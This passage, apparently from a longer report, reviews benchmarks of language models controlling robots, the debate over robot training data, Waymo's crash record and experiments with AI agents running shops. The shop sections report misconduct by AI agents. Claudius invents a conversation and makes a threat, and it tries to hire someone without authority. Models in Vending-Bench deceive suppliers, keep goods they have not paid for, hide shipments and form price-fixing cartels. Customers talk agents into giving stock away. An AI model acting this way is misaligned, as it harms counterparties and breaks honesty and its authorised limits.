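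The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. The scale runs from failure to full success, so the score doesn't show how a person would do using the same controls. Progress was uneven. Opus 4.7 scored 3 per cent on the invisible walls, down from 15 per cent for Opus 4.6, but gained 24 points at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn. Models generally failed when they had to remember a layout, keep track of their own position or plan a long route without looking.

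Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (2026) reports that agents based on strong models from early 2026 failed the hard tasks in BuilderBench, a test of physical building, and suggests that they failed because they explored too little. This explanation may already be out of date, since GPT-6 Astra explored unfamiliar games very efficiently in September, but those games had no gravity or blocks that could topple.

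### Directing a robot

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models direct a robot when the work requires almost no physical skill. The robot was small and wheeled, with a camera and no arms. The model chose simple actions, such as driving forward, taking a photograph, looking at a map or sending a message. Each task was one part of delivering butter to someone in an office.

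Six models tried each task five times. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, using the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where | 0% | 0% | 100% |
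| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score of the models, at 40 per cent, while people scored 95 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 came second with 37 per cent, but there were too few trials to rank the leading models reliably. The gap between models and people is much too large to be due to chance.

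Even Claude's 60 per cent for route planning probably overstates its ability. The task limited each move to 4 metres, and the models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the target, ignoring the walls. Sharrock and colleagues thought Claude had succeeded by luck, when failed moves let the robot drift round a corner. A version of Gemini that Google had trained specifically for robots scored 27 per cent, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

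These models all date from 2025. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, released a different test called AA-Robotics-Sim. In it, models direct a simulated humanoid robot through ten household and industrial tasks. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that each model wrote programs to move the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for themselves. The room's layout and lighting were different in the scored runs.

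GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, including partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 followed with 57.5, and September's GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1. All nine models got full marks for finding their way through a warehouse without moving the packages, which is a clear advance if the task is anywhere near as hard as the navigation in Butter-Bench. Most of the problems began when the robot had to pick something up. The models got a total of five dishes into the rack in 90 dishwasher trials, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine. When they got a box onto a shelf, the robot had always pressed it between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers.

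The reported scores compare models only with each other, so we can't tell how many of the failures are due to the robot's limitations. Having a few programmers write code for the same simulated hands would help. If they couldn't load the dishwasher either, the models' failures would be much weaker evidence that people are better at this task.

Changing the software between model and robot can also make a large difference, as it did in ARC-AGI-3. Laurente-Ticong describes a test by Robocurve, an independent evaluator, in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, which typically took 16.6 minutes and cost $164 each in computing. With controls that let it send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, which took about 4 minutes and cost $13 each.

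Models may also do better supervising a VLA than controlling the arm themselves. In Berman's tests, the best models helped the VLA with tasks it couldn't do alone. On tasks it could already do, the supervised VLA did slightly worse than the VLA alone, because the models sometimes wrongly overruled it.

### Handling objects

When Berman's team had language models move a simulated arm directly, the models completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, even though the simulator paused while they computed. MolmoAct, a specialised vision-language-action model, scored 86 per cent on the widely used set of tasks from which the team had adapted its own.

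This gap narrowed quickly. Understanding Robots reports that in Robocurve's test of placing a block in a bowl, the success rate rose from 5 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 95 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had promoted mainly for using computers. Astra also briefly led the ranking on *RoboDojo* (2026), which has 42 simulated and 18 real tasks, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. But Astra pauses for seconds before each movement. When a piece of paper covered the bowl, Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to remove the paper and put the block in, while a specialised model took seven seconds.

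The German newspaper article *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* (Berliner Zeitung) reports that the 95 per cent success rate came from 19 successes in 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 75 to nearly 100 per cent. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts.

Specialised robots are faster, but developers often train them on the exact task they then perform. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, an Epoch AI review from February, checked whether robots had also managed new objects and places:

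| Task | Success | Speed | Shown with new objects or places? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking goods in a warehouse | Over 99%, from interviews with roboticists | Close to human or faster | Many kinds of goods, but in a fixed setting |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt (Figure) | About 95%, as the company claims | About 4 times slower | No |
| Threading shoelaces (ByteDance) | 83% | About 5 times slower | No |
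| Several difficult tasks, including using a key (Physical Intelligence) | 52% on average | About 5 times slower with the key | Not with other locks |

Google DeepMind's robots plugged cables into the front of a computer and laced shoes, though the lacing took them about four times as long as it takes a person. The company didn't show them lacing other shoes. Among household tasks, Rivière and Denain found evidence that robots could generalise mainly in folding laundry and tidying, which Physical Intelligence's models had done in unfamiliar homes and with new objects. Assembling flat-pack furniture was still far off. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley positioned planks with special handles, and a person put in all the screws.

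A demonstration shows that a robot has done something at least once, but not how often it succeeds. If a robot succeeds one time in five and its makers film ten attempts, the chance of filming at least one success is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89 per cent. Berliner Zeitung describes an impressive demonstration from Stanford and Caltech, in which Astra directed a humanoid robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot threw away spoiled milk and found someone's tablets in a drawer. The system needed no training data from that kitchen, but it already had five built-in skills, such as grasping and opening drawers. The team has shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and parts of the video run at 14 times real speed.

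### The argument over data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and at the company Ambi Robotics, thinks robots mainly lack data. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the words and images used to train a large vision-language model. This seems to be the right order of magnitude. Even without images, a person reading 240 words a minute without sleep would need about 36,000 years to read the 4.6 trillion words that Olmo 3 trained on.

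Robots have no comparable supply of data. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that the data supplier Scale AI had collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data in a year. That is about 11 years of data, or roughly a nine-thousandth of Goldberg's figure. Ten thousand robots recording day and night would need ten years to make up the difference.

The calculation doesn't show that robots *need* 100,000 years of practice. A VLA starts from a model that has already learned what plates and stoves are, so it doesn't have to learn this by moving an arm. The BabyLM results also suggest that a model can learn one ability, such as grammar, from a tiny fraction of the data that frontier models train on.

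In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work, so that they can collect data while they do it. A million working robots would record 100,000 years of experience in about five weeks. Amazon already has more than a million robots, but most have limited autonomy, and those that carry shelves collect no data on how to use fingers.

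More recently, Goldberg told Cuarto Poder that AI-written code could bridge the gap between engineering, which is reliable but doesn't generalise, and VLAs, which generalise but aren't yet reliable. The evidence is mixed. His group helped create CaP-X, a test of how well models program robots. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports that none of twelve frontier models matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt. With a harness that let them revise their work, the models beat trained VLAs on some tasks.

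Longtime roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) predicts that today's humanoid robots won't become dexterous despite the enormous sums investors are spending on training them. His main argument is that robots can't learn touch from video, so even far more video would lack the information they most need. A video of someone opening a jar shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or when the lid begins to slip.

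Some recent results fit his argument. In the humanoid test from November, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile. But those models were writing programs, not imitating videos, so this supports his argument only indirectly. Berman's models received readings from force sensors in the gripper and still failed nearly every time, which suggests that touch data alone isn't enough either.

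Remote control is a more serious problem for the strong version of the argument. People can steer a robot arm through delicate tasks by watching it, often without feeling what it touches, and developers train VLAs on recordings of this. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key without force sensing, though not reliably. Brooks could reply that the operators have handled objects all their lives and can guess by looking how a key would feel. If so, touch is still necessary for learning, but not for every later use of what was learned.

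Robotics companies think training on more physical data will enable robots to generalise. In August 2026, the start-ups Generalist and Skild both showed models that could perform a task after a single human demonstration. Pete Florence, who runs Generalist, told Understanding Robots that he used to worry that all of the generalisation came from the language model, but that his company was now getting it from physical data too. Florence has a commercial interest in this claim, and a product demonstration can't separate the effects of the two sources. Comparing versions of the same model trained with and without most of the physical data would separate them.

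Some laboratories go further and expect robot skill to grow predictably with the amount of data, as prediction does in language models. Even if they are right, progress could be slow. Suppose that every tenfold increase in data halves the failure rate:

failure rate ∝ data<sup>−0.3</sup>

If each tenfold increase in data halved a robot's failure rate, a robot that fails half the time would need about 440,000 times as much data to fail 1 per cent of the time. That rate of improvement is invented for illustration, and real robots can also improve through better sensors or by retrying after a mistake. But predictable improvement can still be slow, and how slow depends heavily on the actual rate.

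Scientific American reports that in 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought useful humanoid robots were a few years away, while Brooks thought the first profitable ones with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Brooks's forecast was only about humanoids, so the robot arms that already make money in warehouses don't contradict it.

### Learning to drive

Driving is the physical skill that allows the clearest comparison between people and machines. Sutskever, citing LeCun, said that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Many American states ask learners for 50 hours, a more cautious figure, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, about 180,000 times that distance.

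That ratio doesn't measure how much practice the system needed, because it leaves out the miles Waymo drove in simulation and with a person behind the wheel, and includes years of paid work by cars that could already drive. The dates are a better guide. The project began in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, so it took a team of engineers eleven years, much longer than a teenager takes to learn to drive.

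But the slow learner became a very good driver. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag opened | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

In the last row, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raises the human injury figure because people don't report every injury crash. The benchmark excludes freeways.

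Waymo chose these methods itself, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, reviewed the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it found that Waymo's cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers over about 50 million miles and had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

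The human average includes drivers who are drunk, half asleep or looking at their phones, as the institute's president pointed out, so a car that beats the average may not beat a careful, sober driver by nearly as much. Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for advice in confusing situations. Still, there is strong evidence that they crash less than people do on these streets.

A machine that learns more slowly than a person can still end up performing better, partly because its developer can copy what it has learned. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person to learn to drive, and its developer then installs the software in 10,000 cars. The practice per car is a tenth of what each human driver needs. The cars can also pool their experience. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* gives an estimate of 850,000 miles for a lifetime's driving. By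 that estimate, Waymo's total is about 320 times the driving experience one person can learn from in a lifetime.

In Chollet's terms, Waymo's system is highly skilled but probably acquired that skill inefficiently. Passengers only need the skill, but inefficient learning becomes a problem when the task keeps changing, which is why homes are harder for robots than roads. Traffic laws and lane markings are similar across a city, and one map can serve the whole fleet, whereas every kitchen has different drawers and its owner may buy new pans.

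Waymo's record also doesn't show that language models can drive, because its cars use a system built for driving, which can't fold a towel or explain a joke. People have filmed Astra driving a car round a parking lot, but that is a demonstration, and a car on a public road can't stop for several seconds while a model works out what to do.

### Whether a body matters

Whether any of this counts against a model's intelligence depends on what "smart" means. A paralysed person can be brilliant, so intelligence can't require a working body. Chen and his co-authors rely on much the same intuition in their example of an alien who communicates only by radio.

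People who think bodies matter can accept the example and still argue that intelligence depends on contact with the world, through which a learner finds out what actions do. Someone who became paralysed as an adult had already spent years handling objects. Even someone paralysed from birth has usually seen, heard and felt the world, and can ask others to move things in it. Sutton and LeCun make similar arguments about learning, and Mitchell adds that abstract ideas also develop from this contact.

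Models can do research mathematics without bodies, so the objection is stronger for physical understanding, such as predicting what a pile of plates will do. Testing it there requires distinguishing poor understanding from poor equipment, which researchers can do by having a person control the same robot remotely. In Butter-Bench, three people controlled the same slow, armless robot as the models and scored 95 per cent, so the models' lower scores came from how they interpreted and planned, not from the robot. The comparison is harder to make for robot hands, because a person has a lifetime of experience with touch and the model may have to work through a slower interface.

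In Butter-Bench's safety trials, one model steered the robot towards a flight of stairs, apparently without taking into account that the robot had wheels, and stopped once the team told it about them. In another case, a model moved closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove off the edge because it couldn't control small movements. The first mistake is a failure to understand the situation, and it seems fair to count it against the model's intelligence. The second is closer to clumsiness, which people don't usually treat as a lack of intelligence, though it matters just as much for the safety of anyone nearby.

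## Practical judgement among people

Many jobs don't need fine manual skill but do need good judgement about other people. A shopkeeper has to guess what customers will buy, notice when one is trying to take advantage, and know when to give way. Practical judgement, or street smarts, means acting well among people who have mixed motives and don't say everything they know. Since 2025, a few companies have let language models run real shops, which gives some direct evidence of how much practical judgement the models have.

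### Knowledge that people seldom state

In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg linked practical judgement to tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing something and rarely put into words. A new manager might learn, for example, that a client who says "no hurry" expects the work by Thursday. To measure such knowledge, Wagner and Sternberg described situations from working life and asked people to rate several responses to each one. People scored well if their ratings were close to those of experienced professionals. Psychologists still argue about how much these scores measure beyond general intelligence.

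Language models tend to do well on written tests of social judgement. This isn't very surprising, since their training text includes a huge amount of advice about awkward colleagues and angry customers. But a written question is easier to handle than the same situation at work, because its writer has already identified the problem, left out most of the irrelevant detail and often listed the possible responses. The task also ends once the question is answered. A manager has to notice the problem first, think of a response, and still be following the situation the next week when somebody complains.

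In a question that spread online in early 2026, someone wants to wash their car and has to decide whether to walk or drive to a car wash very close by. Some chatbots recommended walking because the distance was so short, missing the unstated fact that the car has to get there too. One trick question can't measure practical judgement, however. People in a hurry can also get it wrong, and developers can easily train a model on a question once it is famous.

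### A month behind the counter

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a much longer test, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Staff from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, the company that made the Butter-Bench robot test, stocked it and secretly played the wholesaler.

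The agent, called Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers on the web and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also kept notes, because the full history of the shop would not fit in its input.

Claudius handled some of this well. When someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It started taking pre-orders at an employee's suggestion. Staff almost immediately tested it by ordering sensitive items, and it refused those orders.

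Claudius was much worse at making money. One customer offered 100 dollars for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost 15 dollars online in the United States. Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for 3 dollars next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It also received many orders for metal cubes after an employee jokingly asked for one made of tungsten, a very heavy metal. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and sold them at a loss.

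For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. At the end of March it made up a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee said there was no such person, it threatened to find another company to restock the shop. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Customers talked Claudius into numerous discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It was offering Anthropic employees 25 per cent off when one of them pointed out that employees made up 99 per cent of its customers. A discount that nearly everyone gets is a price cut, and a shop that takes 25 per cent off has to mark its goods up by a third just to cover their cost. Claudius called the employee's point excellent and announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but within days it was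 offering them again.

Claudius would have got full marks for that conversation on a written test, because it accepted the argument and described a sensible policy. But it didn't stick to the policy when the next customer asked for something, and the shop lost money. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job.

### Better tools and a bad boss

The company's December 2025 follow-up, *Project Vend: Phase two*, describes a more successful business. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had a system for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

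One of Anthropic's most useful changes was a simple instruction for Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Customers then got higher prices and longer waits, but Claudius could usually keep its promises. Anthropic compares this to the checklists that companies use to stop employees from repeating old mistakes.

A second agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Even some tungsten cubes became profitable, which was much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them in-house.

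Adding a manager was less successful. Anthropic introduced a third agent as chief executive, called Seymour Cash, to set targets and make Claudius less generous. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Cash's figures were also unreliable. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is about $64 too small.

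Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of Cash, the AI boss. Cash ran on the same model as its AI employee, so it had many of the same blind spots. A human company can also promote a boss who shares the employees' faults, but it can look for somebody different.

Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the staff over the same months, so nobody can tell how much each change helped. Its employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which would have improved the figures even if Claudius had not changed.

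### Customers who cheat

The employees moved on to other tricks, and Claudius was still easy to fool. A product engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. This is a poor test of street smarts, since most human shopkeepers have surely never heard of the law either.

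Other cases are harder to excuse. When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius proposed messaging the unidentified thieves to demand payment. It then tried to hire the employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, one person said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence, and later announced that an employee called Mihir had become the actual chief executive.

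Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal journalists try. Their agents started with 1,000 dollars and, Futurism reports, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish as they went broke. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a description of how the reporters "systematically manipulated the bot" until it gave away all its stock.

These customers were unusual, since few real shops serve people who want the shop to fail and whose colleagues are cheering them on. But a few successful cheats are enough to harm a real shop, because they tell their friends. An agent is also easier to attack than a person in one respect, because a trick that works on one copy will probably work on every other copy with the same model and instructions.

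### A store with human employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real store, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna runs on Claude and manages the human staff. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said the aim was to automate everything and learn from the parts that fail.

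Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed candidates and hired people. It also found painters online, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to the Ukrainian site Bzh.life, which was relaying a Bloomberg report. But it ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the busy weekend hours. It had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

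The founders were right. The store had lost about 13,000 dollars by late April, and Luna calculated that it had to earn about 500 dollars a day to break even. A reporter for the local news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, visited on a sunny afternoon in September and found no other customers. The stock reminded him of joke Christmas presents. The store had 60,000 of the 100,000 dollars left.

Five months' rent comes to 37,500 dollars. If it came out of Luna's budget, it would account for nearly all of the missing 40,000 dollars, and a human manager would have had to pay it too. New shops also often lose money at first. Andon Labs didn't open a second store with a human manager, the same budget and the same rent, so nobody knows how much better a person would have done. However, SFGate's reporter wrote that the store's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

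Luna's handling of its staff is better evidence than the accounts, because it is easier to say what a competent person would have done. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgot it until somebody reminded it, whereas most managers would have raised the problem much earlier.

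The shop assistant Felix Carson told IEEE Spectrum, in remarks that Slashdot reprints, that "it's almost like I'm running the store". Luna looks after deliveries and suppliers, while he and his colleagues do the physical work. Luna sometimes asks him to check something in the back room, and he ignores the request if going would leave the shop floor empty. Luna has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still calls Luna a decent manager and likes how flexible it is when someone needs time off.

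Carson's decision to stay on the shop floor is a good example of tacit knowledge, because nobody had to give him a rule about it. The store works partly because he supplies what Luna lacks, so the results probably overstate Luna's ability. A human manager also relies on good staff, but would normally learn not to send the only assistant into the back room.

*When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* quotes a similar remark from Axel Backlund, the other founder. He said Luna could do each basic task individually, but that "maybe there's something more strategic" that a profitable store needs.

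### A simulated year in business

A test in a real shop is slow and can't be repeated exactly, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation. An agent starts with 500 dollars and a vending machine and has one year to make as much money as it can. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version includes suppliers who try to cheat, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

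The figures below come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), both as of late September 2026. Each figure is an average of five or six runs.

| Model | Developer | Final balance, to the nearest 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 10,900 |
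| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 9,200 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 9,000 |

All of these models turned 500 dollars into at least 9,000, so they can run a simple business profitably for a simulated year. But newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, though this could be chance, since the leaderboard lists a margin of error of about 2,100 dollars for Opus 5.

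Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about 63,000 dollars, four times Astra's total. It calculated this figure from earnings of 206 dollars a day for 302 days, rather than by having people play the game. A simulation's designers can work out a good strategy much more easily than a newcomer can, so a fair human baseline might be far lower, and it would be cheap to measure.

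Claudius had been too nice to its customers, but the 2026 models treated their suppliers badly. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about what they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that didn't exist. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could control the competitor's prices.

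The models also treated each other badly when Andon Labs put several of them in the same market. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that everyone agree on a minimum price, and soon sold below it. In 9 of 12 runs of other simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels, which are illegal in most countries. However, the three models that Andon Labs tested in September did not collude.

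Practical judgement includes knowing what a lie will lead to later. Bluffing about a rival offer is an old bargaining trick that plenty of human buyers use, and a cynic could call this conduct street smarts. But a real supplier who isn't paid stops delivering and may go to court, and others hear about it. If a simulation ends after a year and penalises few of these tricks, a high score may partly reflect conduct that would ruin a real business.

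Honesty didn't clearly increase profits in the simulation. Andon Labs says Claude Opus 4.8 had largely given up the deceptive bargaining of earlier models. It also made less money than Opus 4.7, partly because it coped poorly with agents that tried to exploit it. A good human shopkeeper can usually stay honest and still spot cheats, and it would be useful to test models for both together.

### Haggling for other people

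Models do better when everyone acts in good faith. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. It then haggled for them on Slack for a week in December 2025. Each person had 100 dollars to spend, and nobody could step in once trading began. The agents agreed 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, and on average people rated the deals as fair.

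One man's AI agent bought him a snowboard that suited his taste, but he already owned the same model. He may not have mentioned his snowboard in his interview, but a friend buying him one would probably have asked whether he already had one.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which the deals didn't count. In two of the four markets, it randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5 or the much smaller Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same person for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

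The people hardly noticed the difference, giving Opus's deals an average fairness rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three if everyone chose at random.

This was a friendly market among colleagues, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the sums were small. Someone who sees only their own deal also cannot know that a better agent would have got 27 dollars more for the bike. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an agent's bargaining by how satisfied its owner feels.

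### Inexperienced, too agreeable or badly equipped

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which led it to treat customers as friends to please. If that were the main problem, the errors should mostly favour the customer asking, and they should be rare when nobody wants a favour. The discounts, the free tungsten and Cash's refunds fit this explanation well. Claudius's failure to order the Irn-Bru at once doesn't fit, since a shopkeeper who only wanted to please would have done so.

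The 2026 simulations don't fit this explanation either, since an overly agreeable model should not invent price histories. Perhaps agreeableness depends a lot on the setting, so that an agent gives in to a colleague joking on Slack but not to a supplier in a game about making as much money as possible. If so, developers can change it with training and instructions, but they may make the agent ruthless rather than sensible.

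Poor equipment is a second possible cause. If so, the same model should improve when it gets better tools, and its mistakes should cluster where the tools are weak. Phase two gives this some support, especially the improvement after Claudius had to check prices before quoting them. Luna's forgotten policy also looks like a memory problem, and a simple program that counted late arrivals would have solved it. But somebody has to foresee the need for each program. If people keep adding one after every mistake, they supply a growing share of the shop's judgement.

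The third explanation is that models lack experience of the job. They have read about shops but have never watched a customer pick something up, look at the price and put it back. If so, they should struggle where nobody has written the answer down, such as what people in Cow Hollow will buy on a Saturday. Extra rules should also help less than practice, provided the agent can learn from practice, which the fixed weights described earlier make difficult. Luna's odd stock and its repeated requests to remove the electrical cover are both consistent with this explanation. Anthropic has suggested training models on business decisions by reinforcement learning, which would test the explanation directly.

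On the evidence so far, agreeableness best explains the 2025 discounts, and lack of experience best explains the empty store in 2026. Better tools helped with both but didn't solve either problem. I have limited confidence in this ranking because no experiment has separated the three causes.

A fairly simple experiment would do this. An older and a newer model would each serve the same scripted customers, some honest and some not, with the old tools and again with the new ones.

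Anthropic never put a person in Claudius's position, so we can't tell from its reports how often a person would have fallen for the same tricks. Human shopkeepers should take the same test through the same Slack channel. People can be fooled too. One candidate for a job at Andon Market apologised to Luna for not being able to see its face and suggested that its camera was off. Interrogators in the Turing test described earlier were looking for a machine, and GPT-4.5 with its persona still fooled most of them. A new shop assistant might well believe a confident colleague who said that the whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". But most shop assistants would probably stop giving the staff discount after agreeing that nearly every customer was staff.
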